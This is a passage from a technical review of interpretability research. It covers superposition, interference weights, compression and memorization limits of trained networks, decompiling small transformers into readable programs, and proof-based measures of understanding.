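Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) give another explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. A side path in the original design in effect mixed other inputs into each target, and the network reduced its error by fitting this mixture. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. A network already trained with the mixture also lost its advantage when training continued without it.

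Heimersheim, who worked on that study, and Ferreira da Silva then found a version that does seem to use superposition (*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, 2026). They left out the side path and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. An error of 0.5 counts 25 times as much as an error of 0.1 when squared, and 625 times as much when raised to the fourth power, so the new loss penalizes ignoring half the inputs much more heavily.

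The network still ignored half the inputs with squared errors, but with fourth powers it handled all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input in every case. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and found a similar contrast between the two error measures at four widths.

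Unpacking this network makes it simpler, reducing its weights from 10,000 to 200. The unpacked network has 100 neurons, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight, and computes all 100 functions exactly. But the packed network's outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be, because smaller outputs cause less interference. The unpacked network therefore only approximates the network that training produced.

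Shi and colleagues conclude from these studies that the solution depends jointly on the task, the architecture and the error measure. They also caution that the curves from Bhagat and colleagues come from single training runs. Language models train on a measure of how well they predict text, not on squared or fourth-power errors. Gibson's network used a prediction measure of this type, so it is the more relevant example, though it is still a toy model.

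Researchers can also easily overcount features. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights already makes the ANDs of all pairs of input features readable. A researcher who gave a neuron to every readable feature would build a far larger network than necessary. To find out which features the network uses, researchers have to change them and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

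### Interference in a trained language model

When features share neurons, the connections between them overlap as well. Researchers can calculate how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. Some of these connections are useful, while others exist only because the features' directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the unwanted connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

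Researchers trained a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful weights were positive in both runs, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones was not enough to separate them.

Interference weights are mostly noise that doesn't help the network and can make its predictions worse. They may also be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. An unpacked network has to include the effects of interference weights to compute exactly the same function, but the meaningless connections make it harder to read. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore these weights, though they are not fully convinced.

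In a later Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how much larger a language model becomes when it is unpacked. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its neurons with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The result had about 331 million connections, more than 100 times the original number of parameters. It computes what the original computes, apart from some error from replacing the neurons.

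Some of the largest connections are misleading. For the token "IN", the strongest direct connection favours "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this connection, but whenever it does affect the output, it makes the prediction worse.

Turner and colleagues then removed the connections with the least effect on the output. Removing 70% of them raised the model's prediction error by about 0.01 nats, compared with a training error of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 but still left roughly 50 million connections. When they cut the network to about the size of the original model, performance suffered badly. In a random sample of connections, nearly half improved the model's predictions on average, so there were too many useful ones to read.

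The 331 million numbers come from multiplying smaller matrices with roughly 5 million entries in all, so the expanded model has a short description even though it is long to read. In this respect it resembles the all-pairs task more than the million ANDs, where each unpacked neuron had only two connections.

A much smaller version may be possible. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the connections, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit, though removing many connections at once could have effects that don't appear when each is measured separately. They also suspect that the model would be sparser with different features, such as ones that group tokens by language or part of speech, but they have not yet found such a set.

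## How far trained networks can be compressed

Like Turner and colleagues' unpacked transformer, a network can have a much shorter description than its number of connections suggests. The length of its shortest equivalent depends on how much information its weights contain. Researchers estimate this by compressing the weights, since a compressed version that still works shows that a description of that length is enough. They also measure how much data a network can memorize, since any equivalent must be long enough to hold the memorized data.

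### Exact compression

Lossless compression stores the weights in fewer bits and recovers them exactly, as a zip file does with a document. The compressed weights and the code that unpacks and runs them form a program that computes the same function as the original network.

Many language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the weight's rough magnitude) and 7 for the remaining digits. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026), Tan, Chen and colleagues found that a weight in this format carries only about 11 or 12 bits of information in models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. *ZipServ* (2026) puts the figure at 10.6 bits for several popular models, so their files can shrink by a factor of about 1.5. Nearly all of the saving comes from the exponents. Three of the 256 possible exponents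 account for more than two thirds of the weights, so a compressor can give those exponents short codes.

This saving has little to do with what the networks learned. *LCT* (2026) calculates that random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to the same format carry about 10.5 bits each, so by this measure trained weights compress about as well as them.

Even so, a much shorter exact equivalent may exist, because these studies count how often each value occurs and ignore patterns that link one weight to another. A random-number generator with a short seed could fill a network with weights that also appear to carry 10.5 bits each, even though a few lines of code would reproduce them all. For a network with a billion weights, lossless compression reduces the size from 2 gigabytes to 1.3, which is only an upper bound on the size of the shortest exact equivalent.

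### Quantization and factorization

Engineers can make networks much smaller if they accept some changes to the weights. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. With nine values from −1 to 1, spaced 0.25 apart, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.25 and a weight of 1.4 becomes 1. Identifying one of nine values takes about 3.2 bits.

Factorization replaces a large matrix of weights with a product of thinner ones. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries. A 1,000-by-100 matrix and a 100-by-1,000 matrix have 200,000 entries in total, and their product has the original shape. Most matrices have no exact factorization this small, so the method approximates the original matrix by keeping the directions it stretches most and dropping the rest.

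Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied both methods to Pythia, a family of open language models. They took models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at many stages of training, and compressed each one until its loss (its average prediction error) rose by 0.5. This is a generous allowance, because it means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 40% on a typical token.

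The researchers compared these compression limits with the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights need to be set. The settings near the trained weights whose loss is at most ε higher form a region, and its volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a network has two weights and its loss rises with the square of the distance from their best values. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum then form a disc. Reducing ε to a quarter reduces the disc's area to a quarter, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, the region is a strip, and the same reduction in ε only halves its area, so λ is 1/2. For a network with d weights, λ is d/2 if the loss rises this way in every weight, and redundancy makes it smaller.

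Coarsely rounded weights are more likely to stay inside a large region than a small one. By this reasoning, each weight needs roughly (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits. In the quantization experiments, models with a higher estimated coefficient needed finer rounding. Over long stretches of training, the relation was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98. The relation was looser for factorization, and levelled off late in training for the largest model.

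The close fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because both quantities rise during training and would be correlated for that reason alone. Nobody can calculate the coefficient directly for networks of this size, so Urdshals and colleagues estimate it by random sampling. They warn that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and may be systematically wrong.

The compression limits don't depend on those estimates. They show that the longer these models trained, the less rounding they could tolerate, which suggests that training keeps adding information to the weights. But the limits apply only to these compression methods, and a program in a different form could be shorter.

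### Similar loss, different outputs

A quantized network is only approximately equivalent to the original. Its loss can stay almost the same while many individual outputs change, because loss is averaged over tokens and better predictions on some can offset worse predictions on others.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found the same effect in test scores. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, one 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 changed 5% of the original's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes those answers more often, and some of the new answers happen to be correct.

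*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 open models with the originals, token by token. One measure was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the copy gives them 40%, 50% and 10%, the total variation is 0.1. The average total variation over a text was close to the share of positions where the most likely token changed, with a median ratio of 1.05. Rounding weights to 2 bits changed the most likely token at 94% to 100% of positions.

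The obfuscation guarantee therefore does not cover such a pair, and a small quantized file does not prove that the original has an exact equivalent of that size.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

Researchers train networks on data with no pattern to learn in order to find a minimum length. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, for a total of 704 bits per sequence.

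A model assigns a higher probability to data it has memorized, so a standard coding method can use the model's probabilities to write that data in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorized. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,600 complete sequences. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits stored no additional data.

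Any equivalent program must also contain this information. Suppose the random dataset takes H bits to write down, and a network N compresses it to L bits. An equivalent program T gives the same probabilities as N, so anyone with T and the L-bit message can recover the whole dataset. Almost no random dataset has a description much shorter than H bits, so T must have at least about H − L bits, whatever language it uses and however slowly it runs. The same bound applies to approximate equivalents that predict the memorized data as well as N does.

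At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters filled to capacity would hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, that any equivalent would also have to contain. This extrapolates from the random-data experiments, whose models had at most about 20 million parameters. Printed as hexadecimal digits at 3,000 per page, 450 megabytes would fill 300,000 pages. If the model's weights compressed like those of other language models, its shortest exact equivalent would be between 450 megabytes and 1.3 gigabytes.

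The number of bits a network stores per parameter depends on the experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts the models stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

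*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another type of transformer trained on random labels. At that rate, the billion-parameter model would hold 100 megabytes instead of 450. These figures all depend on the training method, and a better one might store more.

### Facts and the size of the vocabulary

A more recent experiment seems at first to show that facts take up far less room. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) generated random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris, capital of, France". They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all of them perfectly. The width, the number of values the network uses to represent each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920.

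However, the network also has an embedding table, which stores a separate list of values for every token in the vocabulary. Each subject and object in the experiment had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. For the largest dataset, the table had 16,643 rows of 19 values, or about 316,000 parameters, while the rest of the network had 4,617.

The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits. If the 4,617 parameters outside the table stored all of these bits, each would have to hold about 152, which is impossible for a 16-bit or 32-bit number. Most of the information must therefore be in the table. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets with at least 1,560 facts, close to the figure from the biographies.

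They also kept the number of facts at 9,216 but made the vocabulary 48 times smaller by using fewer entities and more relations. The required width rose from 6 to 45. Their figures imply about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one. Shrinking the table therefore moved the information into other weights without making it much more compact. Logarithmic growth in width doesn't mean that the whole network, or an equivalent of it, can grow that slowly.

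Facts with some regularity could be stored in smaller networks. In one dataset every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half the facts followed from the other half. In another, some facts followed from two others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". From 360 facts upwards, both datasets fit in narrower networks than random facts did. When the researchers tuned the training less carefully, all three datasets required the same width.

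### From random data to text

Text is much more predictable than random tokens, so a model trained on it can reduce its loss without memorizing everything. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on web text memorized individual passages until the dataset was too large for that. The models then memorized less about particular passages and got better at predicting new text. The general patterns they learned may take up many weights, but an equivalent program might express them in far fewer bits.

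*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that a language model's capacity for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than its parameter count, because training methods often discourage pure memorization and structured knowledge crowds out isolated facts. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a similar effect by mixing useful biographies with seven times as much junk text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk reduced the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20.

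A billion-parameter model trained on text has therefore probably stored less than 450 megabytes of arbitrary facts. An exact equivalent of the model could be longer than that, because it must also reproduce accidental details of the scores that nobody needs, such as the effects of interference weights. Those details could take more space than the facts.

### Facts and procedures

Nobody can derive a museum's opening year from general principles. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that storing a founding year takes about 9 bits, even when it is already known to fall between 1500 and 2025. By contrast, a procedure such as long addition covers an unlimited number of cases in a few lines.

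Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts of this kind, from well known to very obscure, and tested them on open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points. He also compared newer models with older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the score rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By one published estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given score on reasoning tests halves every three and a half months. If scores on the factual questions had improved at that rate, they would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month.

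Li concludes that procedures can be compressed but facts can't. The evidence for the claim about facts is fairly strong, because it agrees with the capacity experiments. The claim about procedures is less certain, since some of the progress on reasoning tests may come from training aimed at such tests. Li's scores also depend on how often a model declines to answer, so they don't measure stored knowledge alone.

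Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a similar division in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They split its weight matrices into components and ranked them by curvature, or how sharply the loss rises when a component changes. Changing a component that many texts depend on clearly affects the average loss, while changing one that helps with only a single memorized passage barely affects it.

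Removing the low-curvature components made the model much worse at reciting memorized passages and worse at recalling facts. It mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a supplied text. But its arithmetic also got worse, even though arithmetic is a procedure. The weights seem to divide into widely shared and narrowly used components, which only partly matches the division between procedures and facts.

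An equivalent of a network that stores many facts will be long, but it need not be hard to understand. For example, the 49,920 facts in the largest dataset from Basareh and colleagues would fit in a table sorted by subject and relation, where anyone could look them up. The dataset has an answer for every combination of subject and relation, so the table matches the network exactly on every well-formed question, if the output is the answer and not the scores behind it. In a compact code, the table takes about 88 kilobytes, while the network's weights take about 640 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

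Compressing a network's weights shortens their description but doesn't make them easier to read. A losslessly compressed file has to be decoded before anyone can see the weights, and a quantized network has the same connections with less precise weights. In a language model, the facts are mixed with the procedures that retrieve and use them. Nobody has measured how many bits those procedures would take on their own, or tested whether a person could follow them.

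## Small trained networks rewritten as readable programs

It is easier to test whether a person can follow a network's procedure when the network has one small task and almost no facts to store. Researchers have rewritten several such networks as short programs. These programs are the most direct evidence that trained networks can have readable equivalents, although nearly all match their networks only approximately.

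### Translating a transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of one to four layers in the usual way. Each learned one task, such as sorting a list or copying a string, from inputs of up to 50 symbols. The researchers then "decompiled" the networks into programs in D-RASP, much as engineers recover source code from finished software. D-RASP is a variant of RASP, a language other researchers designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute.

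A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token`, which records the symbol at each position, and `pos`, which records the position's number. It has four main operations:

- `select` scores how relevant each position so far is to the current one.
- `aggregate` uses those scores to take a weighted average of a variable over the positions so far. Together with `select`, it does the work of an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions.
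- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, like a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

A transformer adds the output of every layer to one running list of numbers, which mixes information from different sources. The translation separates the sources by creating a variable for every route information can take through the network. Most of these variables still refer to symbols or positions, so a person can tell what each entry means.

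Layer normalization interferes with this separation because it divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation, which depends on all of them. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation with negligible effect. They prove that a network with such constants has a D-RASP program that computes exactly the same function. The program matches the original network only to the extent that the assumption holds.

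The exact program grows quickly with depth. In a network with four heads per layer, each head adds a new version of every existing variable, so attention multiplies the number of variables by five. The MLP then doubles that number if the translation splits it into a separate function for each input. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables it might compare, so the number of these lines grows about a hundredfold with each layer.

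Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent letter in a string. The one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and the four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines, of which all but 40,000 are `select` lines. The same formula for program length gives more than 10^32 lines for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

The exact translation is exponentially larger than the network by line count. It can still have a short description, because the network's weights determine every line, but nobody could read the program itself. The researchers had to give up exactness to get a readable program.

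### Pruning it to a few lines

Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable mask to each connection in the network. They train the masks to remove as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the originals. A removed connection carries a constant that doesn't depend on the input. The procedure prunes whole components first, then individual routes, and finally single `select` operations, so it never writes out all 16 million lines.

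The researchers then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "match identical symbols", "look one position back" or "keep only the largest entry". If no simple matrix fits, they push the learned matrix towards having few non-zero entries, all whole numbers. If no simple function fits, they study examples of the learned function's inputs and outputs.

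Both networks for the most frequent letter ended up as the same three-line program. The first line is:

`a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)`

The empty brackets mean there are no `select` scores, so every position counts equally. If the input is "o b r o" with a marker at each end, then at the final marker `a1` contains 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 each for "b", "r" and the two markers.

`logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k), special_op=(uniform selection))`

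This line gives each letter a score equal to its frequency times 10,000. "o" scores about 3,333, and "b" and "r" each score about 1,667. The last setting makes the program ignore the markers, which could otherwise tie with a letter in a very short string.

`prediction = softmax(logits1)`

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With a gap this large, "o" gets practically all of the probability.

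The program gave the same answer as the one-layer network on 99% of test inputs and the same answer as the four-layer network on 100%, after rounding. It also answered practically every input correctly, while the one-layer network got 98.4% right on the longest strings, so some of their disagreements are probably the network's mistakes. The program therefore solves the task better than the one-layer network but doesn't reproduce it exactly. Its probabilities also differ from the network's, because the researchers chose the factor of 10,000 and compared only the top answers.

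Other extracted programs are nearly as short. One copies a string in which no symbol repeats. It records the symbol before each position, then finds the position whose preceding symbol matches the one it has just written, and writes the symbol at that position. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just written 23, it writes 6 next, because 6 follows 23 in the string.

Another program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It works with averages, so it cannot count brackets directly. But the start marker occurs exactly once, so its frequency represents a count of one. The program allows another opening bracket if the frequency of opening brackets minus that of closing brackets is less than four times the frequency of the start marker.

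### Which networks the method could decompile

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of random test inputs of up to 150 symbols. The program matches on an input if it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted during training.

Whether decompilation succeeded depended mostly on whether a network still worked on inputs longer than those in its training. The researchers found networks that did for eight algorithmic tasks, and the method worked for all eight. For the other three tasks (parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols), no network generalized to longer inputs, and decompilation failed. The researchers also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Networks generalized on 14 of these languages, and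 the method decompiled nine of those 14. It failed on the three languages where networks did not generalize.

The pattern has exceptions. When the researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights, the method also worked on a few that did not generalize. For example, none of the ten networks trained to find the most common bit in each of three interleaved strings generalized, but the method still decompiled two of them. All ten networks trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats did generalize, but the method worked on only seven. Those seven gave four different programs, while all ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter gave the same program.

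When a network generalizes well, any correct program for the task gives nearly the same answers, so a readable equivalent exists before anyone decompiles the network. Decompilation adds evidence about how the network computes its answers. The researchers derived their programs from the network's weights by removing the parts that made little difference, so the remaining steps probably resemble what the network does.

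For a network that doesn't generalize, a matching program must also reproduce its mistakes on long inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on inputs of up to 50 symbols and repeated the decompilation on those lengths only. It now worked for three, but for the other three, replacing layer normalization with constants still destroyed nearly all agreement. A correct program for the task would match those three almost perfectly at these lengths, so the difficulty comes from how the networks compute their answers.

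The line count also understates how much there is to read, since a single line can contain a very large matrix. The sorting program has five lines, but the matrix in its first line has a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers, which makes more than 22,000 entries. The entries follow a visible pattern, and the highest are for numbers slightly larger than the current one. Across all the published programs, library versions replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLP functions.

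Average agreement stayed at about 95% after the replacements. But agreement fell from 92% to 80% for one published program and from 94% to 86% for another, so the most readable versions of these two no longer meet the 90% standard.

### Networks trained for extraction

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes extraction easier by changing the network before training. Its Discrete Transformer stores information as a list of numbers and appends each new result to the list, so information from different sources never mixes. Each attention head learns to copy a number from a single position. The MLP consists of small modules that usually read only two numbers each.

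These choices are gradual at first because training cannot easily adjust all-or-nothing decisions. A "temperature" setting controls how gradual they are. As it falls from 10 to 0.1 during training, each module settles on particular inputs.

The researchers then work out what each part does. They test whether an attention head always attends to the position a fixed distance back, or to the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP module, a search program tries formulas until one fits the module's inputs and outputs. They combine the results into a Python program.

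For a network that reports whether the last two bits differ, one extracted line multiplies the two bits after subtracting 0.41 from each, then multiplies the result by 3.57 and subtracts 0.61. The final output combines this number with the original bits, using more decimals. After algebraic simplification, the whole program becomes

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. The unsimplified code is also short, but few people would recognize what it computes.

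The extracted programs reached an accuracy that rounds to 100% on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, and 98% and 99% on two others. The method failed on a division task, where accuracy was 67%, and on a simulation of magnetic motion, where it was 2%. It also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

Zhang and colleagues could also influence which of several equivalent programs a network learned. A network trained to output the larger of two numbers normally calculates it with a ReLU formula. When the researchers removed the MLP modules, the network learned to find the larger number with an attention head and copy it. In a simulated spring, the usual rule is yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When they hid the two most recent outputs, the network learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. The two rules agree because using the first to replace yₜ₋₁ gives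 the second.

This shows that people can train readable networks for such tasks, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary networks than Huang and colleagues' results. If an answer depends on many positions, a network with this design may need more layers as the input gets longer.

### Modular addition

Researchers were writing networks as formulas before they could extract programs automatically. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers a and b and keeps the remainder after division by p = 113. They found that it places the numbers on circles and combines them with trigonometric identities, as in the clock method. The score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

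cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

for a few whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

With p = 59 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.994, so this term alone hardly separates them. With k = 20, the next number scores −0.53, but some other wrong answers score high. Those answers score low at other values of k, so a few terms together make the correct answer stand out.

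Liao (2024) reports in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that large language models also use circular representations for modular addition. But the later dispute over the clock and pizza methods showed that a formula can give the right answer to every sum and still poorly describe how a network computes it.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed testing explanations more strictly, by using them to prove that a network is accurate. They trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. Running such a network on every possible input establishes how accurate it is without any understanding of how it works. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, this takes about 17 million runs.

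An explanation can make the proof shorter. Suppose the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. A checker can then confirm from the weights that larger numbers get more attention than smaller ones, and that the network outputs whichever number it attends to. These checks involve single numbers and pairs of numbers instead of whole lists.

A proof's length is essentially the amount of computation needed to check it. If a short proof guarantees an accuracy close to the network's true accuracy, the explanation behind it must capture most of what matters for that accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network's mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

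Short proofs still tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than the network actually had. A trained network deviates from the tidy mechanism in many small ways, and if nobody knows a pattern in these deviations, the proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way.

Later studies used the same standard to find gaps in existing explanations. Earlier accounts of modular-addition networks that use the pizza method had left the MLP layer largely unexplained. Yip and colleagues found that this layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve.

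Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful guarantee of the networks' accuracy. Wu and colleagues used a new explanation to prove that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in a third of the time needed to check every case. This is a modest saving on a task that fits in a table of 14,400 entries.

### Tiny networks that resist explanation

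In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. It believes it more or less fully understands the ones with 10 and 32 parameters, but not the one with 432.

ARC defines explaining a network as estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of testing it on examples. It counts roughly one bit for each yes-or-no fact about the weights that the explanation uses, and adds more if the true accuracy is still surprising given those facts. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

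The 10-parameter network takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. The difference between its two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive values of a₀ and a₁ in each of six regions. In four regions it is enough to know which coefficient is larger, but in the other two the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation uses about 40 bits, 22 of them for the two near-equalities, and it led to a handmade version of the network that is always right.

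Analyzing the regions one by one doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter network, which takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate, ARC reduced the number of cases by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers one at a time and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One approximately stores the largest number before the latest one (or zero if all the earlier numbers are negative), and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others help compute what the maximum would be without one particular position. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes this for all ten positions and is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons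 in the handmade version.

ARC has challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. Two readers have since explained more of the network. One found that the activity of four neurons depends mainly on the two largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. The other, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons" and showed that the network becomes a series of linear steps if you know which neurons are active at each moment. But the steps differ for each of the 90 possible placements of the two largest numbers, so writing them all out would take far more than 432 numbers. Keane was unsure whether this met ARC's conditions, and neither reader presented a complete explanation.

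A readable program that usually gives the same answer as a network is easy to write. "Return the position of the second-largest number" agrees with the 432-parameter network on 95.3% of random inputs, which would pass Huang and colleagues' 90% threshold. By ARC's standard, this program explains nothing, because nobody can deduce the network's accuracy from it. It is also not an exact equivalent, which would have to reproduce the network's wrong answers on the other 4.7% of inputs.

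### The limits of small tasks

The researchers in all of these studies chose tasks that already had short solutions. The formal languages have short definitions, and a few lines of code can sort a list or find its second-largest number. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognizing palindromes. A high success rate on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often a network has a readable equivalent when its task has no known short rule, as with recognizing handwritten digits.

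Knowing the rule that produced the training data doesn't always help explain a network either. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* describes a small transformer trained on labels from a hidden function. The solvers worked out how the network assigns labels but didn't recover the function, and they argue that the network never learned it.

An explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined thousands of networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. They found that networks that perform equally well can work very differently internally.

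A failed search does not prove that no readable program exists. Huang and colleagues decompiled networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but not the one for depth 3, because replacing its layer normalization with constants changed its behaviour too much. The depth-3 network itself was about 100% accurate at every length they tested, so the program for depth 4, with the number 4 changed to 3, would give nearly the same answers.

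The choice of programming language can also cause a failure. One of the formal languages that the method could not decompile consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. This rule is short and easy to understand, but earlier theory predicts that C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, cannot express it.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program of this kind, because its training data are so varied. They think it is more likely to contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have already found attention heads in language models that copy text the same way the extracted copying program does.

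## Readable versions of language models

By Huang and colleagues' formula, an exact translation of even the smallest GPT-2 would run to more than 10^32 lines, so researchers have looked for other ways to get a readable language model. Some train a new model under constraints that keep its workings simple. Such a model can be readable without being equivalent to any model already in use. Others replace parts of an existing model with more readable ones, which are useful only if they closely match the originals.

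### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and kept fewer over roughly the first half of training, until about 1 weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, and so closer to an unpacked network than to an ordinary dense one.

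Each model also contains one large, dense table that scores every pair of tokens by how often the second follows the first. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues added it because it is easy to understand despite its size, and because the sparse weights then don't have to store these frequencies.

A full description of a sparse network has to record which weights are nonzero as well as their values. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, recording their positions takes about 11 extra bits per nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of nonzero weights fixed, wider models were both more capable and easier to read. A wider model has more possible positions for each nonzero weight and fewer nonzero weights per neuron.

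The researchers measured readability with 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` comes next. For each task, a search procedure looks for the smallest task subnetwork with an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The procedure removes a neuron or channel by freezing it at its average value over the training data.

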